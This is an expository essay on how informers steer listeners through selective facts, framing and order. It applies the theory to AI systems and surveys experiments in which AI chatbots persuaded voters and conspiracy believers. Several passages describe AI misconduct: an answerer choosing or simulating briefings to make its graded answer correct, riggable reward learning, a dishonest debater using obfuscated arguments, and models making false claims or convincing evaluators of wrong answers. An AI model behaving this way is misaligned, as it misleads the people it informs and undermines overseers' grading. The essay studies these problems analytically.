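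The law made the prosecutor report whatever he found, but most informers can leave out some of what they know. Zeckhauser and Marks (1996), in *Sign Posting*, give the example of a sign that truthfully advertises the low mileage of a used car that is rusting underneath. Nobody could forbid all such omissions, because people have limited time and attention. As *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) points out, we often ask others to be selective, for instance by requesting no more than three letters of recommendation.

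Suppose ten independent facts bear on whether a flat is a good buy. Five double the odds that it is, and five halve them. A buyer who starts at even odds and hears all ten ends at even odds. If the seller mentions only three favourable facts, a naive buyer, who treats them as all there is to know, reaches odds of 2 × 2 × 2 to 1, or a probability of 8/9. Hearing only the five favourable facts would take her to 32/33, and hearing only the five unfavourable ones would take her to 1/33, though every statement is true in each case. The limit on the prosecutor doesn't apply here, because the naive buyer ignores how the seller chose the facts. The seller can nearly always find three favourable facts to mention, so he can nearly always raise her belief.

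A suspicious buyer would ask why the seller stopped at three. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) shows that enough suspicion can force a seller to reveal everything, an argument he credits largely to the economist Sanford Grossman. Suppose a surveyor has graded the flat from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. The seller can show the certificate or withhold it, but can't forge it.

1. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect the average grade of 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their certificates.
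2. Once they do, silence suggests a grade of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Sellers with a 3 now want to show theirs.
3. Silence then suggests a 1 or a 2, so sellers with a 2 also come forward.
4. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, and buyers can infer the grade from their silence.

Economists call this unravelling. It depends on the buyer knowing that the certificate exists. If a third of sellers have no certificate, buyers can't assume that a silent seller has the lowest grade. They would expect an average grade of about 2.3, so sellers with a 1 or a 2 could hide among those without certificates. Showing the certificate must also cost nothing, and the buyer must know what the seller wants, which is easy when someone is selling a flat. A person who consults an AI may have no idea which verdict it favours, if it favours any, and so can't tell whether an omission should count for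 "yes" or for "no".

The unravelling also stops if the buyer can take in only some of the facts. Milgrom shows that the seller can then report the most favourable ones, even though the buyer expects it. In the example of the ten facts, suppose each fact is favourable two-thirds of the time for good flats and one-third of the time for bad ones, so that a favourable fact doubles the odds. About 70 per cent of bad flats would then have at least three favourable facts, as would nearly all good ones. A buyer who knows that she will hear the best three should therefore move from 50 per cent to only about 59, instead of 89. Allowing for the seller's selection corrects most of the exaggeration, but she still can't find out that the ten facts are evenly balanced.

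### Steering by explanation

A listener can demand that the data rule out every rival explanation and still believe something false. *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) imagines that an MBA, a master's degree in business, has no effect on earnings. Able and socially skilled people are more likely to take the degree and also earn more, so the degree and high earnings are correlated. An employee wonders whether the degree raises pay or high earners simply choose to take it.

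The business school tells her about one more variable, work experience, which actually raises pay. In the data, people with more experience are no more or less likely to have an MBA. But among people with the same earnings, experience and having an MBA are related. The only causal explanation that fits these three variables alone is that experience and the degree both raise pay. The school has reported the data accurately, but it has led her to conclude falsely that the degree raises pay.

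Her employer would find it much harder to correct her. If he tells her about ability, she can see that it affects both education and pay, but among people of equal ability, those with the degree still earn more because of social skills, which he hasn't mentioned. To show that the degree has no effect, he must reveal every common cause. Burkovskaya and Starkov find that one or two well-chosen variables are often enough to convince a listener like her of a causal link, but there is no limit to how many may be needed to remove a false one. They also find that no selection of variables can persuade such a listener that the true direction of causation is reversed. Her mistake is to consider only explanations built from the variables she has heard of. If she allowed for hidden common causes, the school's evidence would leave her unsure.

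An informer can steer people without giving them any new facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who offer an interpretation of data that the listener already has. In their main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she thought every chance of success from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The true interpretation in the example is that the same chance applied to all five companies, which implies a 57 per cent chance that the sixth will succeed. The entrepreneur suggests instead that he learned from his failures and that only the last three companies count, which implies an 80 per cent chance.

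The investor has a decent reason to believe the entrepreneur. Two failures followed by three successes would occur 8.3 per cent of the time if his ability changed after the second company, and only 1.7 per cent of the time if it never changed, so the false interpretation makes the results five times as likely as the true one does. But she doesn't allow for the fact that he chose the turning point after seeing the results.

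Considering every possible turning point does not help her much. If she gives each of the four the same initial weight as the true interpretation and averages the forecasts, she still arrives at about 74 per cent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam likewise find that their main conclusions hold when listeners average over interpretations.

Having to fit the data does restrict a persuader. An interpretation that makes the data look unsurprising gives people little reason to change their minds. Nobody could convince a basketball fan that one successful free throw marks a player as the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Persuaders have the most scope when the facts are numerous and largely random, as in financial markets. They can also persuade more effectively with private messages fitted to each listener than with one public message, and an AI that talks to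 people separately can easily send such messages.

If the judge conditions perfectly, what she hears can't leave her worse off on average than if she had heard nothing. The investor has no such guarantee, and persuasion can leave her worse off than if she had interpreted the data herself.

### An answerer that chooses its own briefing

These methods matter most for an answerer whose developers mark its answers against the person's verdict. Suppose it also chooses the briefing. It then picks two things, an answer a and a briefing b, and its answer counts as correct if

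a = V(p, b, q).

With Ines, the answerer gets full marks for "donate" if it supplies one of the seven briefings that lead her to that verdict, and for "refuse" if it supplies one of the other three. The grade therefore gives the answerer no reason to prefer either answer, so any other influence on the answerer, however slight, can determine which one it gives. The grade constrains the answer only when every acceptable briefing leads to the same verdict.

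The same problem arises if the answerer never briefs anyone, and instead chooses a briefing, predicts what a simulated Ines would conclude after reading it, and reports that conclusion. The simulation computes the same V(p, b, q), and the answerer still picks b. It can therefore make either answer correct without manipulating the real Ines, who may never hear of the briefing.

Simulation can even make the problem worse. The real Ines can read only one briefing first, and she may ask awkward questions or talk to her sister. An answerer with a good enough simulation can try thousands of briefings on fresh copies of her and discard those that don't lead to the desired verdict. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* argues that finding the most persuasive way to present the facts can be extremely hard. That gives some protection, but the answerer can use any briefing that produces the desired verdict,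 even if it isn't the most persuasive one.

An answerer can steer in this way without caring whether Ines donates a kidney. Suppose it can't predict her verdict perfectly. After one briefing, it estimates a 60 per cent chance that she will conclude she should donate, and after another, a 95 per cent chance that she will conclude she should refuse. It will score best on average by giving the second briefing and answering "refuse". Training on this grade would therefore favour briefings that make people's verdicts easy to predict, which may be the ones that leave out whatever would make them hesitate.

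*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same problem in AI systems that learn their goals while pursuing them. It compares such a system to a child who will take up whatever career a parent recommends. The child can choose which parent to ask, and banking is easier to succeed in than medicine.

- If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable.
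- If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals what both think. The process is uninfluenceable, because the answer depends on the world and not on what the child does.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other thinks, the child can't improve the odds of "banker" by choosing whom to ask. This makes the process unriggable, although the choice of parent still decides the career whenever the two would disagree.

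Nothing a learner does can change the average outcome of an unriggable process, so the process meets the same condition as the judge's beliefs. Armstrong and colleagues show that this condition is too weak a safeguard. In their example, a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program may arrange to swap the goals, so that if it plays white it will want black to win. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, but the swap makes the program's task much easier, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

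They also describe a "counterfactual" method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The child, for example, could take up the career that the mother would have recommended, whichever parent the child actually asks. Similarly, an answerer's answers could all be marked against the verdict on one briefing that somebody else chose beforehand. Fixing the source in advance takes the choice away from the answerer, as a stipulated procedure is meant to do, but it gives no reason to think that the mother was the right parent to ask.

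### Opposed advocates

Courts don't rely on the prosecutor to design the whole investigation. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, add a defence lawyer to the same trial and let both sides order any tests they like. In their model's only stable outcome, the judge learns the truth and convicts only the 30 guilty defendants.

This is because one of the lawyers can always gain from another test while the judge is unsure. Suppose she thinks guilt is 50 per cent likely and is about to convict. The defence can order a test with a 98 per cent chance of lowering that to 49 per cent, which would make her acquit, and a 2 per cent chance of proving guilt. If she is at 49 per cent, the prosecutor can order a test with a 98 per cent chance of raising her to 50 per cent and a 2 per cent chance of proving innocence. Neither lawyer can take back what the other has revealed, so one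 of them has a reason to order more tests until she is certain.

Competition can also help a less capable listener. According to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), a well-informed and suspicious listener may not need competing informers, as the unravelling argument suggests, while for a naive listener competition is not enough in general. But if the informers' interests are opposed enough, the listener needs less knowledge and suspicion. If a seller mentions all five of the flat's good points and a rival mentions all five bad ones, even the naive buyer ends at the correct 50 per cent.

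This stops working when each side can present only a few facts. The table shows the naive buyer's final belief for three flats, each with ten facts, each of which doubles or halves the odds.

| The flat's ten facts | Seller alone, three facts | Seller and rival, three facts each | Seller and rival, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 good, 5 bad | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 good, 3 bad | 89% | 50% | 94% |
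| 3 good, 7 bad | 89% | 50% | 6% |

If only the seller speaks, every flat looks excellent. If a rival gets equal time, every flat looks as likely to be a bad buy as a good one, even though one is very probably good and another very probably bad. Opposed advocates reveal the balance of the evidence only if the listener can hear all of it. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume this too, since in their model nobody can obscure an opponent's information with useless messages.

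Competition may also fail when the advocates share an interest. Gentzkow and Kamenica change the trial so that the judge must decide whether the CIA got a terrorist's confession legally or by torture. Each lawyer still wants to win, but both also want to keep terrorist organisations from learning about the CIA's methods. Let c be the weight they give this shared concern. If c is below 4, the judge still learns the whole truth. If c is 16, the trial can end with the judge only 25 or 75 per cent sure that the CIA acted legally. If c is above 25, neither lawyer reveals anything. Two AIs from the same company might share an interest of this kind, for example in hiding facts that would embarrass the company.

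Even informers who want the same thing can serve a listener badly. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two informers both end up providing trivial information and withholding important information. All three would prefer the reverse, but neither informer can withhold the trivial information alone, because the other would still provide it.

Who speaks last can also matter. The lawyers in the main model choose their tests at the same time. Fei Li and Peter Norman found in 2015 that when informers take turns instead, adding another one can reduce how much information is revealed. The order matters even more when the listeners are human. If they side with whatever they heard last, as the used-car buyer did, two advocates with equally good evidence have reason to compete to speak last.

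When advocates compete over interpretations instead of facts, Schwartzstein and Sunderam expect the evidence to change the listener's opinion much less. Each side needs an interpretation that fits the data at least as well as its rival's, and the best-fitting ones make the data look unsurprising, so the listener ends up close to her original opinion. Even an honest adviser may do better by offering an untrue interpretation that fits very closely and leads to the right belief, because a rival could offer one that fits better than the true one.

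### Debate between AI systems

AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, deliberately gives two AIs opposed interests. They argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner, so each has a reason to expose whatever the other has hidden or got wrong. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because one debater breaks its case into smaller claims, the other attacks the claim it considers weakest, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can check. A dispute about the risks of donating a kidney might come down to whether a hospital's figures include donors who later moved away, which somebody can look up.

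*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires that, in any debate format developers use to train an AI they want to be honest, honesty be each debater's best strategy when the other is also playing its best strategy. It also describes how a dishonest debater can avoid losing by using an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with the computing power available. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater may be sure that something is wrong without knowing where. If the judge checks a step at random, it will be sound 99 times out of 100. In formats where a debater has to identify the flaw or lose, the dishonest side can force a draw.

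*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules to remove this advantage. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The estimator no longer has to find the false step, because it can call each of the 100 steps 99 per cent likely and still reject the conclusion. The paper proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also always win if it can break its claim into solvable parts in a stable way, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't greatly change the conclusion. But the judge must also reject true claims that have no stable argument, because the format can't distinguish them from false ones.

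These results assume a judge who assesses the final claims correctly, but people's biases affect how they assess claims. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that showing people arguments for both answers helped when the AI's own answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

The greater difficulty for reflective verdicts is that there may be nothing to check the smallest claims against. Suppose a debate about Ines's kidney brings out every relevant fact. The two AIs may still disagree about whether her duty to her daughter outweighs a stranger's need. If Ines is the judge, her ruling on that is another verdict of the kind the debate was meant to establish. Even though she knows all the facts, her ruling may depend on which AI spoke first, as in Gold and List's model. So opposed advocates can remove selection effects if the listener is patient enough, but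 they don't remove order effects.

Debates could help to reveal verdicts that depend on the order of the facts. A debater that expects to lose could present the same facts to a simulated Ines in a different order and show that she reaches the opposite verdict. In a debate that allows only "donate" and "refuse", this would only cast doubt on the other side's case. If it also allowed "it depends on the order", a debater could win by showing that it does.

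## Experiments with AI systems that inform and persuade people

Real listeners may be easier or harder to steer than the idealized judges, buyers and investors of economic theory. Over the past few years, tens of thousands of people have taken part in experiments in which an AI argued for a conclusion. Participants usually rate a claim from 0 to 100, talk to the AI for a few minutes and then rate the claim again. Many experiments have a control group, whose members talk about something else or have no conversation.

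### Voters and policies

In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, researchers randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for rival candidates shortly before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the American experiment had 2,306 participants, and the chatbots had more effect on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate than on those who already supported that candidate. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 percentage points towards her, which Science in Poland describes as about four times the effect of traditional advertising in 2016 and 2020. Among more than 1,500 Canadians, the effect was nearly three times as large as in the United States, but it fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the AI from citing facts and data.

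Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots for Donald Trump moved Harris voters in the opposite direction, toward him. Two similar voters could therefore end up with different opinions because of the chatbot they happened to get. This would be path dependence if both chatbots had given acceptable briefings, but some of what they said was false.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied persuasion about policies instead of candidates. Their three experiments had 76,977 participants, all UK adults, and tested 19 language models that argued for positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points compared with the control group, and a conversation with the model moved them by about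 nine.

The models used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the conversation to the listener added less than half a point on average, although in theory a persuader does better with a private message fitted to each listener. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, they found no clear advantage for interactive messages either.

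More persuasive conversations tended to be less accurate. Overall, an AI fact-checker rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

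The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to supply facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, inaccurate claims had no detectable extra effect on persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

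In another part of the research, the AI drafted at least 12 replies, a second model predicted which would change the listener's opinion most, and the AI sent that one. This is a crude version of testing briefings on a simulated person. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, this method added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for open-source models, but only about 0.6 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. An AI that could simulate a whole conversation might be more persuasive than one that chooses one reply at a time.

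Even without such methods, AI can be more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found this when it compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Its experiments used written conversation, in which an AI can produce facts much faster than a person can type them.

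### Arguing for and against the same theory

There is no independently correct level of support for a candidate, so the election experiments can't show whether the chatbots left people closer to the truth. Conspiracy theories make a better test, because most of them are claims of fact. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) recounts two 2024 experiments in which talking to an AI made people much less confident in conspiracy theories they believed. Their confidence fell by 0.79 and 1.15 times the typical spread in people's ratings. This gives some support to the view that evidence brings people to a single verdict.

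The same method can also lead people into error. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI was then randomly assigned to argue for or against it. The table shows the results of the first three of the paper's four experiments.

| AI | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | Gap between the groups | False claims when it argued for the theory |
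|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 25 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 16 | 5.9% |

In the first experiment, average belief started at about 55. It rose to nearly 69 when the AI argued for the theory and fell to about 43 when it argued against, so two similar groups ended up on opposite sides of 50. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16 per cent of those who heard the case against the theory, but in only 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it.

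The instruction to be accurate cut the rise in belief by almost two-thirds and left the case against the theory about as effective as before. The rise was smaller partly because the AI failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In many of these it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, belief rose by between seven and eight points, which was 64 per cent of the effect of standard GPT-4o.

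This is the closest these experiments come to measuring selection effects. An AI that can't invent evidence can still emphasize suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. Belief also rose by about five points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. But the experiment did not isolate selection, because the AI could choose the order and wording as well as the facts. About one claim in 17 was also still false.

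On questions of fact, a rule requiring accuracy seems to favour the correct side. The researchers' fact-checks rated 91 per cent of the conspiracy theories as false, and under the rule the case against them was more than twice as effective as the case for them. A similar rule might not help Ines much, because an AI could argue accurately both for donating a kidney and for keeping it.

The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by between 16 and 23 points when they argued for a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists instructions to argue for a theory.

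The 1,272 participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to post it. The proportion willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it, but rose by at most nine percentage points when the AI argued for it, even with the models that had raised belief by 16 points or more. People's belief ratings may overstate how far their considered opinions moved, or people may have believed the theory but not wanted others to know.

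### Facts, tone and warnings

To find out why talking to an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories, Costello, Pennycook and Rand changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, whose belief in their chosen theory averaged about 82 out of 100 at the start.

| Version of the conversation | Participants | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 333 | 10.9 |
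| The AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, though the experiment could easily have missed differences smaller than about six points. In a second experiment, with 903 participants, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

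Instructing the AI to inform people rather than persuade them made no detectable difference. In both cases it gave people facts and arguments against the theory, so the instruction to inform may have changed the AI's purpose much more than its choice of material. Listeners therefore have reason to ask what a source has left out, even when the source isn't trying to persuade them.

Warnings may help people resist AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some people to read a general warning before an AI tried to change their beliefs or attitudes, and found that the warning gave some protection. In one of its experiments, another group also learned the AI's specific motives. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference in the conspiracy experiment, but that experiment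 could have missed a moderate reduction.

### Changing how people state their preferences

The way someone asks for a preference can change the answer, as it did with the bets and the job candidates. This matters for training AI systems because developers often show people two examples of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and use the choices to infer what people want. To do this, developers have to assume a rule connecting what people want with what they choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could get people to follow whichever rule the training method assumes.

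The participants compared short clips of a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin, and gains 50 for reaching its goal. By one rule, called partial return, the better clip is the one in which the vehicle scores more points. Another rule, called regret, is based on how many points the vehicle loses by departing from the best possible play, and the better clip is the one with the smaller loss.

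The two rules can give different answers. Suppose the goal is ten moves away, so driving straight there would earn 50 − 10 = 40 points. In one clip the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, and in the other it makes three moves towards the goal and collects none.

| Clip | Points in the clip | Best possible total from there | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves away, two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 + (50 − 13) = 36 | 4 |
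| Three moves towards the goal | −3 | −3 + (50 − 7) = 40 | 0 |

Someone who follows partial return prefers the first clip, and someone who follows regret prefers the second, though both want the vehicle to earn as many points as possible. The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards a particular rule:

- **Displaying quantities.** They showed each clip's partial return or regret while people were choosing, and people followed the displayed measure closely. Developers could seldom do this in practice, because calculating these figures requires them to know already what people want.
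- **Training.** They taught people a rule before asking for their preferences, and people again followed it closely. In a follow-up, people had to learn a rule and then apply it to a different task. This failed for one of the rules, possibly because the training was too tiring.
- **Question wording.** They changed only the question. This also moved people's choices towards the intended rule, but the effect was statistically significant only for certain rules in certain settings.

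Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is a reasonable defence for the game, where the points stay the same however people choose between clips. It is weaker for preferences that people form as they answer, as Kanwal and Tran argue they often do. If Ines has not yet decided how much a stranger's need should count against a risk to herself, training her to compare the options in a certain way could partly determine what she decides. Developers could also make an answerer look more accurate by training the people whose verdicts they use to score it.

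### Judging an answer with an AI's help

An AI can influence people's verdicts without trying to persuade them, because they expect it to be right. Early tests of AI debate tended to avoid this problem by comparing debate with a single adviser who argued for the correct answer only half the time. They found that debate helped judges more. One of these tests, from 2024, also found that judges agreed more often with more capable single advisers, which made the judges less accurate. However, Recchia and colleagues point out that people usually know an AI is right more than half the time. These researchers knew of no published test in which a method of oversight had helped human judges do better than they did when a leading model simply gave its best answer.

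Other researchers had found by 2024 that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers are right. In the later experiments on political persuasion, choosing the replies most likely to change people's minds made the open-source models more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points.

In the larger of two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions were about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, subjects few of the freelancers knew. For each question, they gave a first opinion, saw an answer from GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and it was right 75 per cent of the time.

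On average, doing the research roughly doubled the odds that people gave to the correct answer. But on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, people were even more confident in its answer after doing it. Several said they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4 and took this as a sign that it was right. People's final answers were right about 74 per cent of the time, which was no more accurate than GPT-4 by itself.

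Half the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but the lists gave no overall benefit. When GPT-4 had answered wrongly, subject experts thought that only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer. This is a problem for any procedure in which the AI that gives an answer also advises people on how to check it.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The participants' comments fit this explanation. But everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so the experiment can't show what they would have concluded without it. On some of the questions, an online search alone may mislead most non-experts.

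In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people relied less on an AI when they first read arguments for both possible answers. The 192 participants each answered four questions after talking to the AI, and half of them first read the arguments. Those who did typically multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about three, while the others multiplied them by about five. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the arguments and 69 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 75 per cent.

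An earlier experiment, from 2022, had a more hopeful result: people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues found in the transcripts that, on questions of factual knowledge, people were less often right when they had talked to the AI for longer. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. In either case, the conversations themselves may not have improved people's judgment.

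### How long the changes last

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained, so a nine-point change would shrink to three or four points. Participants were free to read and talk about the issue during that month, but nobody had asked them to, and many may not have thought about it again. The result therefore shows that a nine-minute conversation can have a lasting effect in ordinary life, but not that the effect would survive a month of studying other sources and thinking the question over.

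The effect may have faded because people met good arguments on the other side or because they forgot the facts that had persuaded them, so the fading does not show that they were returning to a settled verdict of their own. If they forgot true and relevant facts, they were less informed after a month than on the day of the conversation, and their later opinions would be a poorer guide to what they would conclude on reflection. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by reminding some participants of the AI's facts a month later and giving others the best arguments against its conclusion.

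New information can also reverse the effect quickly. After the AI without safeguards had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below its level before the experiment. Among people who heard only the case against a theory, belief fell by 12 points, so the first conversation may have had a lasting effect. But the correction dealt mainly with particular false claims, and may have been less persuasive than a full case against the theory. The correction also always came second, so to measure an order effect, the researchers would have to give another group the correction first and see whether the AI could still persuade them.

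## Whether informing can be told apart from manipulating

An AI that promotes a conspiracy theory and an AI that debunks it both try to change people's minds, but most of us would call only the first manipulative. If we could explain why without already knowing the right conclusion, an idealization procedure could exclude manipulative briefings, and the remaining ones might all lead a person to the same verdict. For example, if the three briefings that lead Ines to refuse to donate a kidney were manipulative and the other seven were not, she would have a single reflective verdict.

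Most definitions of manipulation concern how the influence works. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe it as persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons, and succeeds only if these survive their scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that it is hard to separate from legitimate influence.

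These definitions easily cover a lie about the risks of surgery, but they are harder to apply to a leaflet in which every sentence is true. The leaflet has to begin somewhere, and a writer who picks the opening for its effect on the reader is exploiting an order effect. If that is manipulation, almost any carefully written leaflet is manipulative. If it isn't, the definitions fail to rule out accurate briefings that can change a reader's verdict by how they are arranged. Several people have therefore looked for a sharper test.

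### Persuasion that would work for any conclusion

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith discusses a test, which he credits to a conversation with Carl Shulman, that treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. He imagines Bob, a fiery orator who can convince people of anything. If Bob succeeds equally often with true and false claims, the fact that he has convinced someone of a claim is no evidence that the claim is true.

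The conspiracy experiments come close to this test. The AI was about as persuasive arguing for a conspiracy theory as against it when it had no rule on accuracy, but much more persuasive arguing against it when it had one. On questions of fact, a rule against false statements seems to make persuasion depend more on content.

The test also catches influences that few people object to. Carlsmith points out that people grow attached to their home town and family, and would have grown just as attached to different ones. The reason for distrusting Bob is that his success doesn't depend on the truth, and this reason doesn't apply to values if there is no independent truth about them.

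The novel that turns altruists into egoists passes the test, because an author could not get the same result by substituting a message about paperclips. Altruists may still want to exclude the novel. Ines's briefings raise the opposite problem. A good advocate could make an accurate case for donating or for refusing, so a strict version of the test would make both cases suspect and might exclude every briefing she could read.

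### What the person would have thought anyway

Another approach compares the person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms suggested this as a stopgap in 2024 while trying to define a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The AI would lose points for any difference between the two sets of values. Harms admitted this would discourage even harmless conversations about the history of philosophy, and said he knew of no better formula.

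In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) thought the stopgap was worse than Harms had admitted, because even plain, true information can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he too worried about an AI warping his values by telling him a series of facts, but that he meant to protect only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI could tell him the store is closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering, unless the stories were needed to offset some other pressure on him. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection.

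The distinction between values and plans works well for the store but less well for Denny, who would give up his grand piano if he pictured more vividly the lives the money could save. If picturing them changes how much he cares about strangers, Harms's rule forbids it, even though idealization was supposed to bring about such changes. One could answer that Denny cared all along and only learned what his values required. But the same is true of someone who already dislikes suffering and hears about the pigs.

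Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when other people are trying to influence the person. If a campaigner is about to pester Ines with phone calls and the AI blocks the calls, her values will differ from what they would have been without the AI, so the rule counts protecting her as interference. Harms has acknowledged that in the extreme case, the AI might manipulate her on the campaigner's behalf to give her the values the calls would have produced. As a partial remedy, he suggested comparing her values only with what they would be if the AI froze for perhaps a minute. The AI could then block the calls, but small pushes from one minute to the next might still add up.

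Kanwal and Tran propose a softer version. Their AI may change what a person prefers, but it has a total budget for how far the preferences may move from a baseline over some period, and a maximum shift for any one step. These limits would restrain a bad informer without anyone having to classify each influence, but they would also restrain a good one, because an excellent argument and a clever trick use up the same amount of the budget if they move the person equally far. Somebody also has to choose the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran think depends on culture and on the person's stage of development.

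### What the person would conclude after ideal reflection

Byrnes also considers a more demanding test, under which an AI manipulates someone if it pushes them away from what they would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, and counsels them if it pushes them towards that conclusion. Under this test, an AI may teach philosophy, describe the pigs, and block the campaigner's calls, provided that each brings the person closer to their own considered view.

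The difficulty is that the test uses the reflective verdict to define manipulation, when the purpose of defining manipulation was to find out whether there is a single reflective verdict. For Ines, the definition has two consistent solutions:

- Suppose her reflective verdict is to donate. Then the three briefings that lead her to refuse push her away from it and are manipulative. Once they are gone, the other seven all lead her to donate, which confirms the verdict.
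- Suppose her reflective verdict is to refuse. Then the seven briefings are manipulative, and the remaining three confirm that she should refuse.

A reader of Byrnes's post hopes to overcome path dependence by aggregating a person's values over many possible futures and using the aggregated values to decide which futures are legitimate enough to count. But the aggregated values themselves depend on which futures count, so more than one combination of values and futures might be consistent.

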